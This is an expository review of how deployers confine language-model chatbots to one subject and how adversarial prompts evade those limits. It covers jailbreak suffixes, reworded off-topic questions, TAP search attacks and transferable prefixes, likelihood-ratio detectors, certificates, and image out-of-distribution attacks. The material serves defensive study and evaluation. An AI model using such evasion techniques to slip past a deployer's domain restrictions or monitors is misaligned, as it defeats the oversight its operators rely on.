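# Adversarial inputs against likelihood-based domain classifiers in language models

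## How a chatbot is confined to one subject, and what a certificate would promise

Companies and public bodies often deploy a general language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue any text it receives, for a single subject. The model can still write about everything else, so the deployer needs a test to detect off-subject responses. One common test compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the same response. The difficulty is that a user may write a prompt designed to get an off-subject response past the test.

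In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that a health service offers to the public. A user asks it for help with tax fraud, and it declines. When the user repeats the request with a string of meaningless characters at the end, the chatbot gives a five-point plan.

The health service has several reasons to keep its chatbot on one subject. Some users may just want free access to a capable model, which leaves the service paying for computation it never meant to give away. Others may want to embarrass it. A meal-planning tool, for example, drew wide press coverage for the toxic recipes it produced when users entered toxic ingredients. A deployer may also have a legal duty to verify its system, which is hard and perhaps impossible if the system will respond on any subject.

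*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. A language model first classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic and turns away sales pitches and job applications, partly to save the rest of the system computation. Off-topic answers can have more serious consequences in regulated fields. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a clinical research platform whose assistant is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If it recommends a treatment, it may breach regulatory boundaries even when the recommendation is correct. Training a model to avoid harmful content therefore leaves much of this problem unsolved, since most off-topic responses are harmless in themselves.

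The prompt x is the text given to the model, and the response y is the text it produces. The target domain is the set of responses the deployer wants, in this case answers to health questions. Responses in this set are in-domain, and all others are off-domain.

### Confinement by instruction and by training

The easiest way to confine a model to one subject is to put that instruction in a system prompt, which is text that the deployer places ahead of every user's message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants and gave each assistant 50 in-domain questions and 3,351 off-domain ones, mostly factual questions from a standard examination set. They then used another language model to reword every off-domain question so that it looked in-domain but still asked for the same thing.

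In English, Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) refused 99.3% of the plain off-domain questions but only 28.7% of the reworded ones. Llama-3.3 (70 billion) refused 69.7% and 4.2%. Mistral (24 billion) refused the largest share of reworded questions, 76.4%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered. Averaged over Qwen-3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 (27 billion), the share of off-domain questions that the models failed to refuse rose from 12% to 83% when the questions were reworded. (The 70.72% in the paper's introduction is the difference between these averages.) Extra reminders in the prompt helped, by up to 41% for Llama-3.3. Models that also take images seem to do even worse. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that their refusal rates were often near zero when a prompt was the only restraint.

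These are 2025 models, and newer ones may follow a system prompt more faithfully. But the rewording was also a mild test, because the rewording model fitted each question to the assistant's subject without then revising it in response to the assistant's replies. A determined attacker would use an optimised input, which is found by a search that tries many candidates and keeps those that raise a chosen score, such as the probability that the model starts to comply. The search can end at text that no ordinary user would type.

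The information available to the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the score changes with small changes in the input. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and see the outputs, or perhaps only whether each prompt was accepted or refused.

Denying attackers access to a model protects it less than it seems to, because attacks can transfer: an input optimised against one model sometimes succeeds on another. An attacker can therefore run the search on a public model and try the result on a private one. Attackers can also share the prefixes and suffixes they find, some of which, Emde and colleagues point out, work when attached to almost any request.

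The broadest comparison of defences against off-domain requests comes from Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers*. They took Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and tried to restrict it to one kind of task, for instance summarising. Six methods competed:

- a system prompt alone;
- supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples where the right response to any off-domain request is a fixed refusal;
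- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and favours the refusal for off-domain requests and the real answer for in-domain ones;
- a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and decides whether to accept the request;
- circuit breakers, a training method that pushes the internal representation of an off-domain request away from its original direction until the output collapses into repetition;
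- fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.

Without any attack, a model restricted only by a system prompt refused about 32% of off-domain requests when summarising was the permitted task (averaged over the nine other categories reported), and 1.2% when story writing was. Training the model to refuse worked better, but mainly for the kinds of request in the training examples. A model restricted to sentiment analysis, and fine-tuned with refusals of summarising requests only, refused 98% of those requests, 16% of general questions and 2% of requests to detect toxic language.

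The researchers then attacked each method with black-box access, editing only the user's part of the input. The table gives refusal rates for four of their seven attacks, again averaged over the nine off-domain categories for the model restricted to summarising. The first attack adds a competing instruction that permits the off-domain task. The second puts a worked example of the off-domain task before the request, and the third puts a normal in-domain exchange there instead. The fourth, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), is an optimised attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request and keeps the versions that come closest to succeeding.

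| Method | Rival instruction | Worked example | In-domain exchange first | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 29% | 9% | 35% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| DPO | 94% | 57% | 91% | 0% |
| Probe | 99% | 100% | 41% | unclear |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 99% | 91% | 93% | 3% |

Circuit breakers refused nearly all of the fixed attacks but none of those found by TAP's search (last column). When the permitted task was program execution, they did somewhat better against TAP, refusing 26% when used alone and 30% when applied after fine-tuning.

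The probe's TAP result is suspect. Yunis and colleagues call the probe the best method under TAP for sentiment analysis, but its TAP figures in their tables are identical to its rival-instruction figures and include values such as 0.938. They ran TAP on only ten prompts per category because it was resource-intensive, and ten prompts cannot yield a rate of 0.938. The probe also refused 23% of legitimate summarising requests when there was no attack.

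Low refusal rates may also overstate how well the attacks worked. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a word such as "cannot" appeared in its first 30 characters or if it fell into repetition, so a refusal rate of zero doesn't show that the attacker got a useful answer. When they disguised requests in an encoding, every method except the probe let the requests through, but the responses were mostly generic or invalid. The probe refused all encoded requests, including in-domain ones. The researchers still conclude that "none of these methods are even close to perfect", and the table largely supports this.

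### From the probability of a text to a test

All six methods act on the request or on how readily the model answers it. A different approach judges the response after the model has written it, using the probabilities that language models assign to text.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The likelihood of a whole response is the product of these probabilities, one for each token in turn. Suppose a general model L has received a health question, and take the three-token response "drink more water". If L gives probability 1/2 to "drink", then 1/4 to "more" once "drink" is there, then 1/2 to "water" after "drink more", the likelihood is

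L(y | x) = 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16.

(A real model also gives a probability to stopping at that point, which the example leaves out.) Likelihoods shrink fast as texts grow, so logarithms are easier to work with. All logarithms here are to base 2, so the logarithm of 1/16 is −4.

A guide model G is a smaller model trained only on health text. If G gives each of the three tokens probability 1/4, then G(y) = 1/64. The likelihood ratio L(y | x) / G(y) is then 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2, or about 0.67 per token.

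Compare an off-domain response, "hide your income", that a hostile prompt has drawn out of L. Its likelihood under L may well be 1/16 too, because the prompt has made it likely, and L's own probability then cannot tell the two responses apart. To the guide model, though, the phrase is bizarre. If G gives it probability 1/65,536, the ratio is 4,096 and its logarithm is 12, or 4 per token. A rule that accepts a response only when the log ratio per token is at most k = 2 lets the health advice through and stops the tax advice. For a response of N tokens the rule reads:

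accept y if log [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N.

The factor N matters because the log ratio grows with the length of the response. Emde and colleagues give an example in which L assigns every token probability 0.1, while G assigns 0.05 to each in-domain token and 0.01 to each off-domain one. The log ratio then grows by 1 per in-domain token and by about 3.3 per off-domain token. An in-domain response of four tokens reaches 4, which is higher than the 3.3 of an off-domain response of one token. No single limit on the total can therefore separate the two kinds at all lengths, but any limit per token between 1 and 3.3 does.

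The classifier uses a ratio because of a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose a text comes from one of two sources, and the probability that each source gives to every text is known exactly. A test can err by refusing an in-domain response (a false rejection) or by passing an off-domain one (a false acceptance). Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given limit on the rate of false rejections, no test has a lower rate of false acceptances than the one that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The deployer still has to choose the threshold, and a lower k stops more off-domain responses but also refuses more in-domain ones.

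That optimality carries over to chatbots only loosely. G approximates "health text", and L is a rough stand-in for "everything else". More seriously, the theorem applies to texts drawn at random from one of two fixed sources. An attacker who varies the prompt until something passes is neither source, so an error rate measured on random texts may not hold for the texts the attacker finds.

### What a deployer can claim

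A deployer who has built such a test, or used any of the six methods above, might make one of three claims about it.

Testing a chatbot on a list of prompts is mostly useful for exposing bad systems, and the results cover only the prompts on the list. Qwen-3 would have passed such a test with 99.3% on the plain questions from Lei and colleagues, but rewording the same questions lowered its score to 28.7%.

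The claim "it fails rarely on prompts drawn like these" is statistical and can be quite strong. If 3,000 prompts picked independently from ordinary traffic produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on that traffic is below about 0.1%. Some published guarantees for language models take this form. The claim depends on future prompts coming from the same source, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and it can be one that ordinary traffic would never contain. Such a prompt can succeed every time even if the failure rate on ordinary traffic is 0.1% or far lower.

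"It holds for every prompt" is the claim that answers an attacker, because it leaves no prompts over for a search to find. Emde and colleagues give it an exact form. Let M be the certified system, that is, the general model together with the rule that accepts or rejects its responses. An atomic certificate for a response y is a number ε(y) with a proof that

for every prompt x: M(y | x) ≤ ε(y).

The bound for a given response is fixed before the attacker picks a prompt x, so it holds for any x, including one from an attack that nobody has invented yet. Defences without such a proof tend towards what *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), the project page for the same work, describes as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each new attack calls for a new repair. VALID, the method that Emde and colleagues propose, gets its bound from a guide model that never receives the prompt.

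One response is not a subject, so the definition needs extending. The forbidden set F contains the off-domain responses that the deployer wants to prevent. It may leave out meaningless strings, which are off-domain but do no damage. A domain certificate is a single number ε that holds for every prompt and every response in F:

for every prompt x and every y in F: M(y | x) ≤ ε.

Nobody can list all of F, so the researchers compute the certificate over a finite test set D_F of forbidden responses. The certificate therefore covers all prompts but only the responses in D_F, and a forbidden response outside D_F could have a worse bound.

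To show how small ε should be, Emde and colleagues imagine a system that handles ten requests per second and a deployer who can tolerate one response from D_F a year. Ten requests per second is about 315 million a year, and they arrive at an ε of roughly 10⁻⁹. At that level, any one forbidden response would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, even if every request were an attack. But the certificate bounds each exact text separately, while the deployer cares about the whole set. If D_F holds a thousand responses, a bound of 10⁻⁹ on each one still allows about 315 forbidden responses a year in the worst case. A user who wants tax advice will also accept it in any of a vast number of wordings. Adding up the atomic certificates over all of F would bound the probability that such a user gets a forbidden response. Emde and colleagues write down that sum but don't use it, because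 F is far too large to add over.

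## Image detectors that accept unfamiliar pictures

Researchers were testing pictures for familiarity long before they tested chatbot responses. A classifier trained to tell frogs from trucks will also label an X-ray as one or the other, so its users need a warning when a picture is unlike the training data. Researchers call such unfamiliar pictures out-of-distribution. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training a second model to assign each picture a likelihood, then rejecting pictures whose likelihood is low.

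### High likelihood for the wrong pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this test can fail badly. They trained three types of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood each model gave to photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN. The first model, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from those before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. The second, Glow, converts a picture into simple random noise through reversible steps. The third, a variational autoencoder, compresses a picture into a short code. All three gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they were trained on.

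The researchers reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely picture. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen and 2.389 on house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the average log likelihood of a house number was about 3,300 bits higher. A Glow model of clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) also assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST), with 1.833 bits per dimension for digits and 2.958 for clothing. Neither averaging five separately trained models nor stopping the training early helped. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

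Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to how much the pixels vary. The two datasets have roughly the same average picture, but house numbers stray less from it. Using a quadratic approximation around that average and a simplified version of Glow, the researchers showed that the expected log likelihood of SVHN exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by an amount proportional to

12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃².

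Each term belongs to one colour channel, and the number in it is how much the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in that channel. The value of a depends on the weights found in training. Squares are never negative, so within this approximation no choice of weights gives CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. By the same reasoning, pictures with less contrast should score higher. When the researchers pulled the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, the likelihoods rose, and pictures of one flat colour scored highest, at 0.589 bits.

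A model can assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers and still never generate one. The same thing can happen with a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are so many sequences with about ten tails that one of them nearly always comes up, while 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. The sequences that a source tends to produce make up its typical set, which need not include the most likely sequence.

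In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjectured that image models behave like the coin. They proposed a test that flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of M pictures it computes

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |,

where p(xₘ) is the likelihood of one picture and H is the average negative log likelihood of the training data. The test flags the batch if the result is larger than nearly all batches of familiar pictures would give.

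With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches when M was 2 and all of them when M was 10, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. It does less well when the unfamiliar pictures have ordinary likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, even with 25 pictures in each batch. A deployer who judges one chatbot response at a time also has no batch to average over. An attacker could exploit the fact that the test accepts any picture whose likelihood is near H.

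### Dividing out the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) corrects the likelihood with a second model. One of its tasks is identifying bacteria from short pieces of DNA, where the classifier regularly receives DNA from species that nobody had catalogued when it was trained. The likelihood of a piece of DNA depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is a poor guide to whether the species is known. Similarly, the likelihood of pictures of clothing had a correlation of 0.85 with their share of black pixels.

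Their remedy treats an input x as a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, and assumes that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) × p(x_S). A second model p₀ trains on corrupted copies of the same data, in which random substitutions have replaced some of the pixels or DNA letters, usually 10% to 20%. The corruption destroys the specific patterns but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score is

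log [p(x) / p₀(x)].

If both models describe the background equally well, p(x_B) and p₀(x_B) cancel, leaving only the ratio for the meaningful part. A high score means the input is familiar. The chatbot rule instead has the familiar model G in the denominator, so it accepts low scores.

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false ones. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for random guessing. If it is below 0.5, the unfamiliar input usually scores higher.

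| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUC, likelihood | AUC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gains on pictures are large, but the researchers used a further set of unfamiliar data to choose the rate of corruption. The result for bacteria is probably a better guide to hard cases, because the familiar and unfamiliar species are close relatives. Ren and colleagues found that the ratio worked better the further a new species was from the known ones. A deployer who wants to separate medical advice from veterinary advice, for example, has a problem more like telling related bacteria apart than telling clothing from digits.

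All these unfamiliar inputs came from existing datasets. Nobody searched for a house number or a bacterium that would raise the ratio, so the table gives no evidence about an attacker who searches for such inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many image detectors rely on the classifier's own confidence instead of a density model. The classifier computes a score fₖ for each class k, and the softmax formula turns each score into a probability by dividing e^fₖ by the sum of these terms over all classes. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and a detector can reject pictures with low confidence.

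Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this fails for a very common type of network. ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Take almost any input x to a ReLU network and multiply it by a growing number α. The confidence then approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data. The proof has five steps:

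1. Each ReLU unit is either off or passes its value on unchanged. While no unit switches, the whole network is a fixed linear formula plus a constant. The switches divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own formula.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never enters it again. As there are finitely many regions, the path αx must eventually stay in one of them for good.
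3. In that last region, every class score is a straight line in α, with slope sₖ and constant aₖ: fₖ(αx) = α sₖ + aₖ.
4. One class has the steepest slope, except for a negligible set of inputs x. (This requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is hard to imagine in a normally trained network.) The lead of that class over every other class grows in proportion to α.
5. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), with one term for each other class. As the leads grow, every term goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1.

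With two classes, when one score exceeds the other by α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to calibrate confidence, only delays the rise.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues tested valid pictures. They scaled up random noise until a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixels back to the permitted range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting pictures.

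They also attacked the detector directly. Starting from a noise picture, a search changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 so as to raise the confidence. The results for three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 show how little a test on random inputs says about optimised ones:

| Training | AUC, random noise | AUC, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| Low confidence required on random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 |
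| Low confidence required on optimised noise (ACET) | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The classifier in the middle row separated random noise from photographs perfectly, but the search almost always found a picture that fooled it. None of the optimised pictures looked like an animal or a vehicle. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) runs a similar search during training and teaches the classifier to give low confidence to whatever the search finds. ACET seemed to solve the problem for noise, but its AUC was no better than normal training's on real photographs from a related dataset (CIFAR-100).

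A detector may withstand a search for adversarial pictures only because the search was weak. Training for low confidence on unfamiliar pictures tends to make the confidence flat around them. The gradient there can be exactly zero, so the search has no direction to follow even if a confident region is close by. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) avoided greatly overrating some defences only by adding pictures that were optimised against other models and also fooled these defences.

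In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) combined several searches from different starting points and found ACET and a related defence, ATOM, much weaker than they had appeared in an earlier evaluation. They retrained both on CIFAR-10 and attacked images of house numbers by changing each pixel by at most 0.01. The AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.046 for ACET and from 0.944 to 0.241 for ATOM. These were new models with different training data, so the better attack does not explain all of the drop from the 2018 figures. Training was also unreliable, and some runs produced almost no robustness.

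### Certificates inside a small ball

Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated an upper limit on confidence instead of searching with an attack. The limit holds for every picture in a ball around each unfamiliar picture, including those an attack would miss. The ball contains all valid pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.01, a change that is hardly visible.

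The method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network. Consider a unit that computes 2u − 3v from two pixels, u = 0.5 and v = 0.2. With ε = 0.01, u lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and v between 0.19 and 0.21. The unit's value is then at most 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.45 and at least 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = 0.35. This range becomes an input to the next layer, and the calculation continues up to the last one. There it gives an upper limit u_kl on the difference between the scores of any two classes, fₖ − f_l, and hence a limit on the confidence:

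confidence ≤ the largest value, over all classes k, of 1 / Σ e^(−u_kl),

where the sum runs over all classes l. The limit is always valid but may be too high, because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at once, even if no single picture could cause that.

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) is a training method that lowers this limit for a large collection of unfamiliar pictures. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which fits none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the trained model's confidence provably stays below 22.7% throughout the ball. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

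Bitterwolf and colleagues summarised these limits over a dataset with a guaranteed AUC, which replaces the confidence on each unfamiliar picture with its upper limit. A classifier of house numbers reached a guaranteed AUC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.03, and still classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly. The reverse task, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, was much harder. Full GOOD training reached a guaranteed AUC of only 0.569 against house numbers, and its AUC without an attack was 0.755, compared with 0.877 for normal training. The researchers attributed this to the training outliers, which included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A version called GOOD80 enforces the limit only on the 80% of training outliers where this is easiest. For handwritten digits against letters, the AUC was 0.990 without an attack, but the guaranteed AUC at ε = 0.3 was a practically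 useless 0.033.

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids most of the loss in ordinary performance by splitting the work between two networks. A small one, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that picture x is familiar, and interval bounds certify its output. A large classifier of any design gives class probabilities c(k | x) on the assumption that the picture is familiar. With K classes, the combined output is

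p(k | x) = d(x) × c(k | x) + (1 − d(x)) / K.

When the discriminator's output d is low, every class gets nearly the same probability. Since c(k | x) cannot exceed 1, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × D, where D is the certified upper limit on d. With ten classes and D = 0.2, this limit is 0.28. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the large classifier.

ProoD also fixes the problem that Hein and colleagues proved. It forces the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. As an input grows, the non-negative values entering this layer also grow and drive d(x) towards zero. The confidence then approaches 1/K instead of 1, under a mild condition that held wherever the researchers checked it.

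Meinke and colleagues compared the methods using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, house numbers as the unfamiliar set, and ε = 0.01. Outlier exposure, in the second row, trains a model to have low confidence on a large set of unfamiliar pictures but does not account for attacks.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUC, no attack | AUC, attacked | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
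| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

The last two columns are nearly equal for ProoD, so even a perfect attack could do little more damage than the ones the researchers ran. GOOD80 did better under those attacks, but its true worst case could lie anywhere between 0.434 and 0.768. ProoD loses almost no accuracy or ordinary detection performance, but its guaranteed AUC of 0.533 is barely better than chance. The guarantee rose to 0.674 on larger pictures of animals, with aircraft as the unfamiliar set.

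An AUC is also an average over all thresholds, but a deployer has to pick one. When Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, no method they tested, including their own, gave a useful limit on the share of attacked unfamiliar pictures that would also pass. The guaranteed AUC also doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the starting picture. The researchers considered a measure that takes the worst case over all unfamiliar pictures, but didn't use it because a single picture with high confidence would bring it close to zero. That worst-case measure is the relevant one for a chatbot that anyone can query.

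In work from 2026, detectors still perform much worse under attack than without an attacker. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes ROSS, an addition to existing detectors that rewards inputs whose score stays stable. For a detector based on the classifier's confidence, ROSS raised the AUC under attack from 0.057 to 0.375. Even with ROSS, an attacked unfamiliar picture would outscore a familiar one in more than 60% of comparisons.

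A certificate can also hold while the detector misses nearly everything. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep updating themselves from the inputs they receive. Its certificates limit the rate of false alarms and the share of wrong examples that the detector stores. In a test of 360 runs, an attacker moved unfamiliar inputs step by step towards their nearest familiar neighbours, and the certificates held every time. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught, which no certificate covered, fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. (Inputs that have moved three quarters of the way to a familiar one are arguably no longer very unfamiliar.)

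The certificate in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that the detector refuses every adversarial example within a set distance, though as a result it also refuses some unaltered inputs. The guarantee covers familiar pictures that an attacker has altered slightly, so it doesn't establish how the detector handles unfamiliar ones.

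### Why a small ball does not fit text

All the image certificates above, from GOOD to ProoD, cover every picture within a set distance of the original. A pixel is a number, and changing it by 1% of its range gives another valid picture that looks the same to a person. Every picture within that distance of a chimpanzee photo therefore still shows a chimpanzee, so it makes sense to demand low confidence on all of them.

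Tokens have no such scale, since nobody can change a word by 1%. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence about a drug dose can reverse the advice, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still ask for the same thing. The number of possible variants also grows very fast as more tokens change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 20 tokens has about 5 × 10²⁷ variants that differ in five places. Language models convert tokens into lists of numbers, and one could draw a ball around those, but most points inside it would not correspond to any text.

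Even a good distance measure for text would not restrict the attacker much. The ball used for pictures is based on the assumption that the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. A chatbot user who wants free tax advice has no reason to stay close to any earlier prompt and can type whatever works, including the meaningless suffix in the example from Emde and colleagues. The response is no easier to enclose in a ball, because advice on hiding income is just as off-domain even if every word is replaced.

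## Likelihood ratios of fine-tuned language models as a domain test

A likelihood ratio needs only the probabilities that two language models give to the same text, so it avoids the problem of measuring distances between texts. Researchers have mostly applied it to users' messages, to decide whether a system should answer them, but the same calculation works on responses.

### From scrambled sentences to a general model

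In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), Gangal, Arora and colleagues took the likelihood ratio that Ren and colleagues had used on DNA and applied it to language. They studied an assistant that handles about a dozen kinds of request, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. Annotators who knew these categories wrote sentences that fell outside them, such as "fix a pot of coffee", and other annotators checked each one. The resulting dataset, ROSTD, has about 4,590 off-domain sentences.

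The researchers trained one small language model on ordinary assistant requests and a second, the background model, on the same requests with about half the words replaced at random. On SNIPS, another set of assistant requests, dividing the first model's likelihood by the background model's raised the AUC from 0.817 to as much as 0.940.

On ROSTD the result depended on how the researchers drew the replacement words. The AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.964 when they drew words in proportion to the square root of their frequency, but fell to 0.936 when they used the frequency itself, which had been the best choice on SNIPS. These figures don't support Gangal and colleagues' claim that the ratio always outperforms the likelihood alone. The best AUC on ROSTD, 0.982, came from a ratio that also used the category labels of the training requests.

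In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) dropped the scrambled text and used a general language model as the background. They start from Neyman and Pearson's ratio for a text x, p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_in is the distribution of in-domain texts and p_out is the distribution of off-domain texts. A model fine-tuned on in-domain text can approximate p_in, but p_out is unknown because users may send anything.

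Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that p_out gives every string the same probability. Nearly all possible strings are gibberish, though, while most off-domain texts that people send are ordinary language. A base model, meaning the general model before fine-tuning, has learned from a vast range of ordinary language, so it should be a better substitute. The score is therefore

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

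and a high value marks x as off-domain. Its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

log S(x) = Σ [log p_base(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log p_fine-tuned(xₜ | earlier tokens)].

A common word such as "the" gets about the same probability from both models, so it adds almost nothing to the score. If the fine-tuning data were legal documents, "plaintiff" would usually lower the score, because fine-tuning would have made that word more likely.

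Many organisations already have both a fine-tuned model and its base model, so the test needs no further training. But a fine-tuned model keeps most of what its base model learned, including how to write about other subjects. Emde and colleagues' guide model was not trained on other subjects, so it should give off-domain text a much lower probability than a fine-tuned model would.

### The detection figures

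Zhang and colleagues tested the score with Llama 2 and Mistral models, and the table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For SNIPS, they treated requests about weather and restaurant bookings as off-domain. For the spam tests, they fine-tuned the model only on legitimate messages.

| In-domain texts | Off-domain texts | AUC, likelihood | AUC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | Sentences from film reviews | 0.009 | 1.000 |
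| Newsgroup messages | Whole film reviews | 0.773 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests | ROSTD | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | Two held-out kinds of request | 0.942 | 0.995 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Requests outside its 150 categories | 0.820 | 0.915 |
| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.719 | 0.992 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.957 | 0.810 |

The 0.009 in the first row is mostly due to length, since newsgroup messages are much longer than single sentences and therefore have lower likelihoods. The perfect scores beside it are less impressive than they look, because an earlier method that measured distances between texts' internal representations had already scored 1.000 and 0.990 on the same two pairs.

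CLINC150 is closer to what a real deployer faces, because its off-domain requests resemble the in-domain ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the off-domain requests would also reject 38.6% of legitimate ones, which few deployers could accept. A method that used the category labels reached an AUC of 0.982 on the same data.

In an earlier study with GPT-2, a much smaller model, the ratio performed worse than another method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to scale. They may be right, but the benefit of scale seems to stop at some point. Between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the AUC went from 0.917 to 0.915 on CLINC150 and fell from 0.866 to 0.810 on text-message spam.

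The spam result matters most for security because spammers were the only writers in these tests who had tried to evade a filter. Many had misspelled words on purpose. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model assign a misspelling a low probability, so it adds little to the ratio, and the message looks less off-domain than it should. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to their assumption that off-domain text is ordinary language. When they fine-tuned the base model on spam, the AUC for text messages rose to 0.999, but this requires having examples of the attack in advance.

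### Scoring the question or the answer

Short questions contain little text from which to compute the ratio. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a specialist model answer each question, then computed the ratio for the question, for the answer, for the two together, and for the answer given the question. They used versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. The off-domain questions in the table are about encyclopedia passages (SQuAD 2.0), yes-or-no facts (BoolQ) and everyday practical tasks (PIQA). The values are AUCs.

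| Specialist | Off-domain set | Question | Answer | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
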